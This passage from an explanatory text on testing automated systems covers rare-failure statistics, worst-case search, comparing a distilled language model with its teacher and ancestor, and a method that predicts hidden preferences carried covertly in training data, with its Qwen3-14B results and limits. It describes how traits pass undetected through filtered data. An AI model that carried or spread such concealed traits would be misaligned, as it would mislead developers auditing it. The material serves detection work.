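A closed-loop test can reveal the drift that silent running misses. A stress test deliberately makes conditions hard, for example by delaying sensor readings or suddenly changing demand. The copies of the reactor controller passed most tests with familiar demand but failed most tests with unfamiliar demand.

Random simulation is a poor way to find rare failures. If each trial independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is

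$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a system has a failure rate of one in 100,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 trials will find no failures. The same system would fail about ten times in a million uses. It takes about 300,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If 10,000 trials find none, auditors can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, a limit 30 times the true rate.

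In *worst-case search*, the tester looks for failures directly. They can work backwards from a failure, as Bak and Tran did with aircraft collisions, or start with a near miss and keep adjusting the conditions to make it worse.

Finding a failure proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often it will happen. If a search finds no failures, that proves the system is safe only if the search covered every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the computation needed for one well-known method of proving properties of neural networks grows exponentially with the network's size, and that a comparison of several methods found none that was both complete and practical for large problems.

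The search also needs a definition of failure, and the boiler's logs, for example, don't contain one.

### Comparing a model with its teacher and its ancestor

A developer who trains a language model on another model's outputs should keep the teacher and the *ancestor* (the new model as it was before this training) for comparison. If the teacher and the new model both favour owls but the ancestor doesn't, the preference probably came from the teacher, perhaps through subliminal learning. If the ancestor already favoured owls, the preference probably predates the training. If only the new model favours them, the training probably introduced the preference. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the developer has to ask each question many times.

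The comparison covers only the questions someone thinks to ask, so looking inside the models may help. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found clear differences between the internal activations of fine-tuned models and those of their ancestors.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Wang and colleagues' own method tries to predict unwanted behaviour from the training data, before any training takes place:

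1. Give the ancestor each training example and record its activations at the end of the example.
2. Average these records into one list of numbers, $h$, for each layer of the network.
3. Ask the ancestor test questions while adding $\alpha h$ to its activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
4. Count how often the unwanted answer appears.

They tested it on training data that carried a hidden preference, after people and language models had removed anything visibly related to that preference. The table gives the percentage of answers in which one model, Qwen3-14B, named the target.

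| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

A keyword search and a language model acting as a judge detected none of the four. The new method did well on pandas and the United Kingdom. It predicted a modest rise for Reagan, but the trained model named him almost every time. It predicted a rise for New York, but the trained model almost stopped naming it. Training on ordinary data also made the model name New York less often, so the hidden preference probably did not cause the fall, but the prediction would still have misled a developer.

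The method also predicted that training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety would make unsafe answers more common, but it overestimated the increase. The share of unsafe answers rose from 40.8 to 44.9 per cent, and the method predicted 52.1 per cent.

The method probably works less well in practice than these results suggest, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't tell which strength is best. In the safety example, the prediction was 46.9 per cent at a strength of 1, 52.1 per cent at 2 and 1.1 per cent at 3, where the added numbers disrupt the model's answers. Every example in the preference data sets came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

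The method took about seven and a half minutes of processor time for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for training. A developer could simply train a model of that size and test it, but the saving would matter more for a larger model. The method also needs test questions about the right subject, unlike the search by Hu and colleagues, which recovers a teacher's hidden instruction from the data.

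### Which test finds which flaw

In the table, "yes" means a test can detect the flaw directly if its requirements are met, and "partly" means the test detects only some forms of the flaw or gives indirect evidence of it.

| Test | Random error | Bias | Blind spots | Lost margins | Hidden teacher traits | What it easily misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each label | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Whether the labels are correct | Records of how the data arose |
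| Comparing the copy with past decisions and outcomes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | A copy that is too lenient | Outcomes of accepted cases |
| Outcome test | No | Partly | No | No | No | Bias masked by differences in risk | Outcomes for each group |
| Comparing strict and lenient decision makers | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | People whom everyone refuses | Cases assigned by chance |
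| Random acceptance | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Cases too dangerous to accept | Money, and limits on harm |
| Silent running | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Results of actions not taken | The old procedure still in use |
| Paired inputs | Yes, if repeated unchanged | Partly | No | No | No | Bias carried by correlated facts | Access to query the model |
| Closed-loop stress test | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Rare failures | A realistic simulator |
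| Worst-case search | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | How often failures occur | A simulator and a known limit |
| Comparison with teacher and ancestor | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Traits nobody asks about | Both older models |
| Prediction before training | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | The size or direction of a change | The ancestor's internals and test questions |
| Search for a hidden instruction | No | No | No | No | Yes | Weaker traits behind the main one | The training data and a suitable model |
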